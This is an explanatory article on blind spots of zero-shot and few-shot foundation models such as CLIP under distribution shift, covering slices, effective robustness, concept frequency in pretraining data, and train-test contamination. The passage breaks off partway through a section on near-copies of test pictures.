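# Blind spots of zero-shot and few-shot foundation models under distribution shift, and how to find them

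## What zero-shot and few-shot models are and what counts as a blind spot

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad collection of data, which other people then apply to their own tasks. Examples include language models, image-text models such as CLIP, and models that take both images and text and answer in text. The older way to apply such a network was to train it further on labelled examples of the task, often thousands of them. Many users now skip that step and instead describe the task in words, which is zero-shot use, or add a handful of solved examples, which is few-shot use.

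Without labelled data, there is also no test set. A team that labels ten thousand photographs can hold some back to measure accuracy. Someone who sorts photographs by typing in a list of class names has no labelled photographs to test on, and usually relies on scores from public benchmarks, whose pictures may look quite different from their own. The model may then have a blind spot, which is a group of inputs, such as one kind of photograph, on which it fails repeatedly without anyone noticing.

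### Classifying images from a list of names

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is the standard example for images. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. It was trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training pushed the embeddings of an image and its own text towards the same direction, and the embeddings of mismatched images and texts apart. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

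To classify a picture, the user writes one prompt per class, for instance "A photo of a {label}." with the class name in place of the label. The text encoder turns the prompts into embeddings v₁ to v_K, and the image encoder turns the picture into an embedding u. CLIP computes the cosine similarity between u and every v, divides each by a number τ called the temperature, and applies a softmax, a function that converts any set of scores into probabilities that add up to one:

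p(class k | image) = exp(cos(u, v_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u, v_j) / τ)

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. Because τ is small, slight differences in similarity become large differences in probability. Radford and colleagues made τ a learned parameter but kept it from falling below 0.01. With two classes and τ at 0.01, similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 give probabilities of about 95% and 5%.

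The probabilities for the names on the list add up to one, whatever the picture shows. If the list holds only "cat" and "dog", the model labels a toaster as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains more generally that softmax scores are relative scores among the known classes and need not measure whether an input belongs to any of them.

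The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. Pictures on the internet rarely come with one-word captions, so a full sentence is closer to the text the encoder saw in training. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the sentence template above raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues also reported that zero-shot CLIP was much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

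In earlier computer vision, "zero-shot" meant recognising categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues used it more broadly, for performance on datasets that the model had not trained on, so "zero" refers only to the number of examples the user supplies. They assembled CLIP's training data by searching for pictures whose accompanying text contained any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The data therefore very likely included captioned pictures of most classes in an ordinary benchmark.

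Few-shot use of CLIP commonly means fitting a small linear classifier to the embeddings of a few labelled pictures per class. In 2021, CLIP's zero-shot classifier matched, on average, a linear classifier fitted to four pictures per class. According to Radford and colleagues, this is because a class name specifies the concept directly, while a single picture contains many things the label could refer to.

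### Giving a language model a task

A language model continues a text, so the user puts the task in that text. In zero-shot use, the user writes an instruction, such as a request to label a customer's message as "billing", "delivery" or "other", followed by the message. The model's continuation is the answer. In few-shot use, the user places several correctly labelled messages before the new one. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe this as in-context learning, in which input-output pairs in the prompt guide the model without changing its weights. Training the model further on the same few labelled messages is also few-shot use, but it changes the weights. Models that take images and text work in the same way, with images in the prompt.

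CLIP can only choose from the list, whereas a language model can produce any text, including a label that isn't on the list or a fluent but wrong answer. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such failures silent, because nothing in the output marks them as failures. Any error rate for free-form answers depends on how someone decides which ones count as correct.

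### Distribution shift and the trouble with "out-of-distribution"

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which someone trained, adapted or tested a model and the data that arrive in use. Write x for an input, y for its correct answer and p for how often something occurs. Yang and colleagues separate three kinds of shift by what changes:

- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change, while the right answer to a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. A shop classifies products from studio photographs, and customers start to send in pictures from their phones. A shoe is still a shoe.
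- Label shift: the frequency of the answers p(y) changes, while the inputs that go with each answer, p(x|y), look as before. In winter a larger share of chest X-rays show pneumonia, but pneumonia looks no different from how it looked in summer.
- Concept shift: the right answer p(y|x) changes. Yang and colleagues' example is the question which team Messi plays for. A model with training data from before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain when the answer has become Inter Miami.

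Zhao warns against naming the type of shift without checking that the part of the distribution assumed to be stable has not changed. A new hospital may use a different scanner, which is covariate shift, and also a different rule for what counts as disease, which is concept shift. Methods that assume covariate shift will not correct the concept shift.

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from a reference distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. In the classical setting, the reference is the training distribution P, and Zhao writes the expected error on a new distribution Q as the expected error on P plus a term for the added error of moving from P to Q. This term is not guaranteed to be small. Suppose Q contains a kind of input that never occurs in P, and there are two possible worlds whose correct answers agree on everything in P but differ on the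 new kind. Both worlds yield the same training data, so a learner with no other information produces the same model in both, and that model is wrong on the new inputs in at least one of them.

P is hard to define for a foundation model. Wang and colleagues point out that training runs in stages, each with its own data: pretraining on a very broad collection, then training on instructions with good responses, and often then on human preferences. An input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. For example, a programming request in an unusual format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but nothing in the instruction data. The model then has the knowledge to answer but may fail to follow the instruction, which requires a different fix from missing knowledge.

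Secrecy makes this worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and newly added companies, though most companies scored in both years also dropped. Training data were among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a high score on "unfamiliar" data reflects generalisation or domain contamination, where the training data already include data of the same style or kind.

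One way around the problem is to train a model on data whose contents are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small character-level language model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain essentially no spelling mistakes. It then added one typo to each of a chosen percentage of the words. Typos are out-of-distribution for that model almost by construction, and the percentage sets the size of the shift, but the model is only a toy.

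Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, instead change the definition of OOD. They regard the boundary between ID and OOD as ill-defined for vision-language models, which have no closed list of categories for a new one to fall outside. They count an object in a picture as OOD if it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form. To find candidates, they look for low or oddly ranked scores from contrastive models such as CLIP, then have people check the results. They also report negligible overlap with the training corpora of open-source models. But because the selection starts from poor model scores, the set is at least partly a set of difficult pictures, and lower accuracy on it does not by itself measure unfamiliarity.

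For most practical purposes, it is enough to call data out-of-distribution relative to a named reference, such as ImageNet's test photographs. Others can check that claim, whereas they mostly can't check a claim that data is out-of-distribution for GPT-5.

### Slices, blind spots and failure modes

A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs taken at night or questions that contain a negation. A blind spot is a slice on which the model's error rate is much higher than its average, but whose high error rate the model's standard evaluation does not reveal. If the benchmark reports accuracy on night photographs separately, poor accuracy on them is a known weakness, not a blind spot.

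The part about error rates follows Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. For a classifier f and a labelled dataset D, they define a blind spot as a coherent set of images Ψ within D on which performance is far below performance on the rest: p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D∖Ψ), where p is a measure such as recall. They give no threshold for "far below", so marginal cases remain a matter of judgement. A set is coherent if its images are united by a concept people can understand. Without that condition, any random handful of misclassified images would count as a blind spot, because the classifier's accuracy on them is zero.

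A description also makes a finding usable. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) told participants in its user study that learning a model has 35% accuracy on all pictures of tennis rackets without people is much more informative than learning it has 30% accuracy on some set of 20 images. With the first finding, a developer knows which pictures to collect.

A failure case is a single wrong output, and a failure mode is a recurring pattern of wrong outputs with a common cause. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a failure case for language models as a test input for which a verifier rejects the model's output after comparing it with a reference answer. It requires the cases in a failure mode to share an error mechanism, so that they are grouped by how the model fails and not just by topic. For example, a language model that overlooks the word "not" will make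 the same mistake in questions about law and cooking, and these mistakes belong to one failure mode. A blind spot, by contrast, is a set of inputs, some of which the model may get right.

A high average accuracy can hide poor performance on a small group of inputs. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 photographs with 95% accuracy overall, but only 40% accuracy on the 300 taken at night.

| | Inputs | Errors | Accuracy |
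|---|---|---|---|
| Night photographs | 300 | 180 | 40% |
| All others | 9,700 | 320 | 96.7% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The night photographs are 3% of the inputs but account for 36% of the errors. They lower overall accuracy by only 1.7 points, not much more than CLIP gained on ImageNet from a better prompt template, so someone who sees only the 95% overall accuracy has no reason to suspect them. Suppose a security firm adopts the classifier, and 30% of its photographs were taken at night. Overall accuracy drops to about 80%, even if accuracy on each group stays the same. Zhao calls such a change in the mixture of groups subpopulation shift.

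### Errors that are not blind spots

Every imperfect model makes scattered mistakes. If the 500 errors in the example had fallen at random, the night photographs would have received about 15 of them and rarely more than 25, so chance does not explain the actual count of 180. This reasoning holds only if the evaluator chose the slice before looking at the errors, because a search through thousands of slices will turn up some that look bad by luck. Plumb and colleagues describe a related trap. Suppose a model is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people, but a search algorithm designed to find errors returns only the 10% it got wrong. The user then sees an accuracy of zero on zebras with people instead of 90%. The safeguard is to describe the suspected property in words, collect new inputs that have it, and measure again.

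Some apparent failures come from flaws in the test. Huang and colleagues note that ambiguous prompts and wrong reference answers, which are common when a program generates the questions, can be mistaken for weaknesses of the model.

Other inputs are hard for every model, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to read. Running several models on the same inputs helps to identify these. Lin and colleagues did something similar when they separated the candidates that all their contrastive models flagged, about 18,000 in the final benchmark, from the roughly 22,000 on which the models disagreed. But models with similar training data can share a weakness, so their agreement does not prove that the input is at fault. Comparing models with people also helps. In 2021 Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and reading traffic signs, all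 of which people do reliably without special training. They doubted that a zero-shot test of detecting tumours in lymph nodes means much, because almost no human has experience with that task either.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, often so slightly that it still looks like ordinary data, as Yang and colleagues explain. A blind spot can cause failures without any deliberate alteration, for example on photographs taken at night. Measuring a blind spot therefore means estimating how often the model fails on the inputs it receives in ordinary use, whereas testing for adversarial inputs means checking whether any harmful alteration exists.

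A failure pattern is emergent when nobody specified it in advance. (The word also describes abilities that appear as models grow.) Fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such patterns because their designers chose the prompts, tasks and failure criteria beforehand. Records attached to the data, such as the time and place of a photograph, let a developer compute accuracy for each group, but Plumb and colleagues object that collecting the relevant records requires the developer to foresee every kind of systematic error. They cite models for diagnosing skin cancer that sometimes relied on the ink marks some dermatologists draw around a lesion. A clinic that records only age, sex and skin type cannot use those records to compute accuracy on marked lesions.

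## Effective robustness and its dependence on the reference test set

Published evaluations of CLIP and similar models under distribution shift usually report effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with that of other models with similar in-distribution accuracy. Much of CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from this score. The score depends on which test set the researcher treats as in-distribution, and when the models were trained on different data, that choice can reverse the result.

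### The linear trend

Effective robustness builds on the finding that a model's accuracy on one test set can closely predict its accuracy on another. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) took pairs of test sets, one from the models' training distribution and one from a shifted distribution, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. One pair was CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later attempt to collect similar pictures. The 1,060 models tested on this pair fell almost exactly on a line, with an R² of 0.997. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.) For 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2, a similar re-collection of ImageNet's test set, R² was 0.996. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers lay on the same line as modern neural networks. A larger network, longer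 training or more training pictures from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

The trend is straightest on a stretched scale, because accuracy cannot rise above 100%. One such scale is the logit:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

On the logit scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%, since both roughly double the ratio of right to wrong answers. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which applies the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function and has a similar effect.

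*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every picture has a difficulty d, every classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the normal cumulative function. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on that set is

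Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

On the probit scale, accuracy on the first test set is a linear function of s. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but probit accuracy on it is also linear in s, so plotting the two probit accuracies against each other gives a straight line. The derivation assumes that the same pictures are difficult for all classifiers, which may not be true of classifiers with different training data.

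The good fit on a probit scale may also be partly luck. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports an almost identical fit from two straight line segments on the ordinary accuracy scale, and concludes that trends that only look linear on a probit scale arise under more general conditions than exactly linear ones. Similar trends also appear outside image classification. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports R² values between 0.94 and 0.99 on four new test sets for models that answer questions about a passage of text.

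The linear relation does not hold for every shift. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stays curved, even on a probit scale, for datasets with spurious correlations, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A linear baseline would be misleading in such cases, so anyone who reports effective robustness should check the fit first.

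### Effective and relative robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced the measure to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They give the example of two models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses only five. To compare them fairly, Taori and colleagues subtract what an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would reach:

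ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here ρ(f) is the effective robustness of model f, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of a model with ID accuracy x. To find β, a researcher fits a line to a set of baseline models on the logit scale and converts the result back into an accuracy:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

The slope w and intercept b come from the fit, and expit is the inverse of logit. If β(80%) were 65% and β(90%) were 78%, the first model's effective robustness would be 10 points and the second's would be −2 points.

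Relative robustness measures whether a change to a model, such as a new training method, raises its OOD accuracy. If f′ is the changed version of f, then

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

A useful change to a model should improve both effective and relative robustness, but some changes improve only one. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist adversarial inputs on the worst frame from short stretches of video. Average effective robustness was 6.7 points, but average relative robustness for the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 points, so those versions were on average less accurate on the hard frames than they would have been without that training. In the extreme case, a classifier that guesses at random loses no accuracy under a shift but is useless.

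Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and fitted their baseline to 78 standard models. Most techniques for improving robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, which are shifts between sets of unaltered pictures. Gains on synthetic shifts, such as added noise, seldom carried over to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't help consistently. Several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had −0.23.

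### CLIP's advantage and its cause

Zero-shot CLIP did far better. In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested it on seven natural distribution shifts, on which ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet model, made five times as many mistakes as on ImageNet. CLIP models narrowed the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy under shift by up to 75%. A reduction of that size would shrink a 40-point gap to 10 points.

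CLIP differed from the ImageNet models in several ways, so the result did not show which difference mattered. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of prompts at test time, and the contrastive training method. Earlier work had ruled out size, because a model trained on a random subset of the data is less accurate but stays on the same line.

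To test how language in training affects robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on these pictures and texts with CLIP's method, and others on the same pictures with class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. The caption-trained models reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so this experiment alone leaves some doubt about whether stronger models would behave the same way.

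In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tested whether a network trained without a language model could be as robust as CLIP. They used 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC, a Flickr collection known to produce robust CLIP models. They took a network pretrained on the pictures alone and trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

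The remaining candidate explanations for CLIP's effective robustness also failed. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's advantage. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers train on a wide variety of pictures without labelling them.

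### Adding a second reference test set

If the advantage comes from the training data, ImageNet is a questionable reference, because it is in-distribution for the baseline models, which trained on it, but not for CLIP. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem by comparing models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models' line when the reference was held-out YFCC images. This happens because a model does relatively poorly on a reference set unlike its training data, so the line predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model then exceeds.

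Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two reference sets, one for each training distribution:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the model's accuracies on the two reference test sets, and the fit is a plane instead of a line. The plane is fitted to models trained on either dataset or on a mixture of the two. Effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted accuracy.

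In an invented example, a CLIP model has 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 45% on a set of sketches. ImageNet-trained models with 60% on ImageNet typically reach 25% on the sketches, so the CLIP model has an effective robustness of 20 points. The evaluator then adds a second reference set of captioned web pictures, on which the CLIP model has 70% accuracy and those ImageNet-trained models about 40%. The fitted plane has w_x = 0.4, w_y = 0.62 and b = −1.01.

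| | ImageNet | Web pictures | Predicted on sketches | Actual on sketches | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained model, both references | 60% | 40% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| CLIP model, ImageNet only | 60% | not used | 25% | 45% | 20 |
| CLIP model, both references | 60% | 70% | 42% | 45% | 3 |

The CLIP model still labels 45% of the sketches correctly. Only the prediction has changed.

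The real results followed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues averaged effective robustness over four OOD sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R (art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes), ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) and ObjectNet (objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints). In the table below, LAION is a public collection of captioned web pictures, and OpenCLIP is an open collection of CLIP models.

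| Models | ImageNet as only reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet (LAION comparison) | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The predictions also became much more accurate, with R² on ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982 in the LAION comparison. The models in the first three rows were used to fit the regression, which tends to pull their averages towards zero. The OpenCLIP models are a stricter test because they were not used in the fit. Their average advantage almost disappeared too, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

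Fang and colleagues' finding is compatible with this one. The training data produced the advantage, and little of it remains once the prediction accounts for a model's performance on that kind of data. The second reference set removes exactly the benefit that a user hopes to get from varied training data, which is a fair objection if the question is how useful CLIP is. But anyone who raises it concedes that CLIP has no general ability to cope with shifts beyond what its data provide.

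The two-reference method requires a test set for each training distribution, so the evaluator must know what the models trained on. Outsiders seldom know this for current commercial models. In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) looked for a single predictor of accuracy under shift that needs only ImageNet. They measured how serious a model's mistakes are by the distance between the predicted and correct classes in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as less serious than mistaking it for a car. Across 36 vision models and 39 image-text models, accuracy under shift followed a single line when plotted against the average seriousness of ImageNet mistakes, but not when plotted against ImageNet accuracy. This result is a correlation. The paper proposes that models with milder mistakes rely on features that carry over to new data, but only a small simulation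 directly supports that explanation.

### Synthetic corruptions

CLIP's advantage also depends on the kind of shift. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet's test pictures at five strengths. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, compared CLIP models with standard ImageNet models of the same architecture. These are their accuracies for ResNet-50:

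| Test set | Standard model | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is far more accurate than the standard model on renditions and sketches, but much less accurate on corrupted photographs. With ViT-B/16, a stronger architecture, the standard model reached 60.1% on ImageNet-C and CLIP reached 43.9%. Part of this gap reflects CLIP's lower accuracy on clean pictures, and Wang and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having comparable effective robustness outside the natural shifts. So CLIP is not unusually fragile there for a model of its accuracy, but it lacks the advantage it has on natural shifts.

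The reason is unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP's training data contained no such corrupted pictures. However, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with similar noise, blur and compression in LAION-400M, and argue that most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. OpenAI never released CLIP's training set, so outsiders cannot check how common such pictures are in it. Li and colleagues add that CLIP may score well on older OOD test sets because its training data is more similar to them. Earlier experiments with LAION-Natural, a version of LAION limited to natural photographs, support this explanation for drawings and other renditions.

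### Controlled comparisons and remaining uses

*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) defends a narrower version of the original claim. It acknowledges that no model stands out when YFCC is the reference, but keeps ImageNet as its own reference. The paper compares zero-shot CLIP models of five architectures with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet and, for four of the architectures, with models trained only on ImageNet. The zero-shot models had the highest effective robustness on five natural shifts, fine-tuning reduced it, and the models trained only on ImageNet had none. The three groups ranked in the same order by the ratio of average accuracy under shift to ImageNet accuracy.

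Because the architectures match, network design cannot explain these differences. The comparison does not resolve the objection from Shi, Carlini and colleagues, though, because both measures still start from ImageNet accuracy, which is higher for models trained on ImageNet. Someone who needs to label drawings can ignore this dispute, because accuracy on ImageNet-R does not depend on any reference set. In the ResNet-50 comparison, CLIP labelled 60.5% of ImageNet-R correctly and the standard model 35.1%. It is unclear whether CLIP would do as well on a kind of picture that its training data lacked.

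Effective robustness is most informative for models with the same training data. If two methods use the same images and one produces models above the line, the data cannot be the reason. Shi, Carlini and colleagues do not intend their version, which uses two reference test sets, to replace the single reference in this case, but it gives a better comparison when the training data differ and are known. If a model's training data are undisclosed, high effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference may mean only that its data differ from the baseline's.

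Effective robustness can also help locate weak slices. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet test pictures by factors such as pose, colour and background. For each factor, they plotted accuracy on the labelled pictures against overall accuracy and looked for models above or below the trend. Across 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models, CLIP was more robust on six of ten factors, including texture, colour and object size, less robust on pose and partial views of an object, and about the same on background. Among the CLIP models, those trained on LAION did better on shape, while those trained on OpenAI's data did better on pose and background.

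A model with high effective robustness overall can still be weak on objects in unusual poses. The baseline, a line fitted to a whole test set, can likewise hide subsets on which models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy do worse. The OODSelect method searches for such subsets.

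## Concepts and image styles missing from the pretraining data

If CLIP's accuracy on unusual pictures comes from its training data, some of its blind spots should be concepts and image styles that are rare in that data. The data may contain few pictures of a rare bird species, for example, or few pencil drawings. Researchers can check for these gaps in models trained on public collections such as LAION. For models with undisclosed data, they have to rely on specially built tests or on predictions from a few labelled pictures.

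### Counting how often a concept appears

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 evaluation datasets. In a classification test, a concept is a class name, such as "tench" (a fish) or "brushing teeth". In tests of image search or image generation, it is a noun from a caption or prompt. They counted these concepts in five public collections of between 3 million and 400 million captioned pictures, in three steps:

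1. **Captions.** A program reduced the words in each caption to their dictionary forms and built an index from words to captions. For a concept of several words, it kept only the captions that contained all of them.
2. **Pictures.** RAM++, a model that tags pictures, received the list of concepts with a short description of each by GPT-4. It then scored how likely each concept was to be in each picture. The researchers accepted only scores of at least 0.7, which avoids false tags but misses some true ones.
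3. **Both together.** A captioned picture counted towards a concept only if the caption and the picture both matched it.

The third step matters because captions often don't describe their pictures. The caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5.3% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36.5% of YFCC's. When people checked 200 random pairs from each collection, they judged 7% of the LAION-400M pairs and 40.5% of the YFCC pairs to be mismatched.

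For CLIP models, Udandarao and colleagues found a log-linear relation between accuracy and frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of times the concept appears in the training data, and a and b depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in n adds b points. If b is 6, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds six points, and the next six points take 9,000 more. The "exponential data" in the title refers to this growth in the number of examples needed.

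The table gives average zero-shot accuracy for concepts of different frequency:

| Times counted in training data | ResNet-50, trained on CC-3M | ViT-B/16, trained on YFCC | ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-400M | ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 20.8% | 51.8% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 13.9% | 25.1% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 20.2% | 29.7% | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 32.9% | 38.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
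| 1,000–10,000 | 44.3% | 46.0% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

For the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, the three tenfold steps above the 1–10 row add about 5, 4 and 9 points, so the relation is only approximate.

The top row is harder to interpret. For the two smaller collections, accuracy is clearly lower on concepts with a count of zero. For LAION-400M, it is about the same as on concepts counted one to ten times, and slightly higher for the larger model. Udandarao and colleagues describe their counts as noisy and leave the zeros out of their main plots. Such a concept may still appear in the data under another name, or in pictures whose captions don't mention it, so the 60.4% is not evidence that CLIP recognises things it has never seen.

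The trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million pictures most similar to ImageNet's test set from a 200-million-picture version of LAION. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pictures and captions with a different mix of concepts, and in CLIP variants with modified training methods. Earlier work had found similar frequency effects in language models.

These checks don't rule out that rare concepts are also harder. Many of the rarest are bird species, such as Cassin's finch, or aircraft variants, such as the Airbus A310, which would be hard to tell from similar ones even with plenty of examples. Many frequent concepts are everyday objects, and some come from tests with only ten classes. Since the table pools 17 classification tests, part of the rise from row to row may reflect easier choices. Separating the effect of frequency from that of difficulty would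 require adding pictures of a concept to the pretraining data and holding everything else fixed.

### The rarest concepts

Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in all four collections compared, and the correlation between concept frequencies in any two of them was between 0.63 and 0.97. Switching to a model trained on a different web collection may therefore leave much the same gaps.

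To test models on such concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built a dataset named *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of them appear fewer than about 100 times in LAION-400M. The researchers downloaded pictures posted after January 2023, to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. The final set has about 130,000 pictures. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet:

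| Model | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-400M | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| ViT-L/14, trained by OpenAI | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| ViT-H/14, trained on a filtered web collection (DataComp-DFN) | 83.4% | 71.9% |

Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was shrinking. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Rarity is probably not the only cause of the gap, because the test contains many species and aircraft that are hard to tell apart.

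Users of an image-text model can check for missing concepts by searching LAION's captions for their class names. Because concept frequencies are similar across web collections, a very low count suggests that the class is probably rare in the model's pretraining data too, even if that data is undisclosed. A high count is weaker evidence that the class is well covered, since a common word may usually refer to something else.

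### Near-copies of the test pictures

Concept counts don't measure style, so a collection may contain thousands of photographs of dogs and no drawings of them. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's advantage on tests such as ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R to its training data, but did not establish which property of the data mattered. Varied pictures might have taught the model features that carry over to new styles, or the data might already have contained the styles that the tests treated as new.

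That second possibility has two versions. Sample contamination means the training data contains the test pictures or near-copies of them. Domain contamination requires only that the training data contain pictures in the same style, such as sketches of different objects.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's pictures, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. They also measured how close each test sketch was to its most similar training picture, using the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings. CLIP correctly labelled about 35% of the sketches without a close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

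This correlation does not prove that the similar pictures caused the higher accuracy, because sketches with many similar pictures in LAION may simply show common objects in a common style. So the researchers removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again. They started from a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training pictures. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. Afterwards, LAION was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was.

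| Test set used for pruning | Pictures removed | Accuracy on that test before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |

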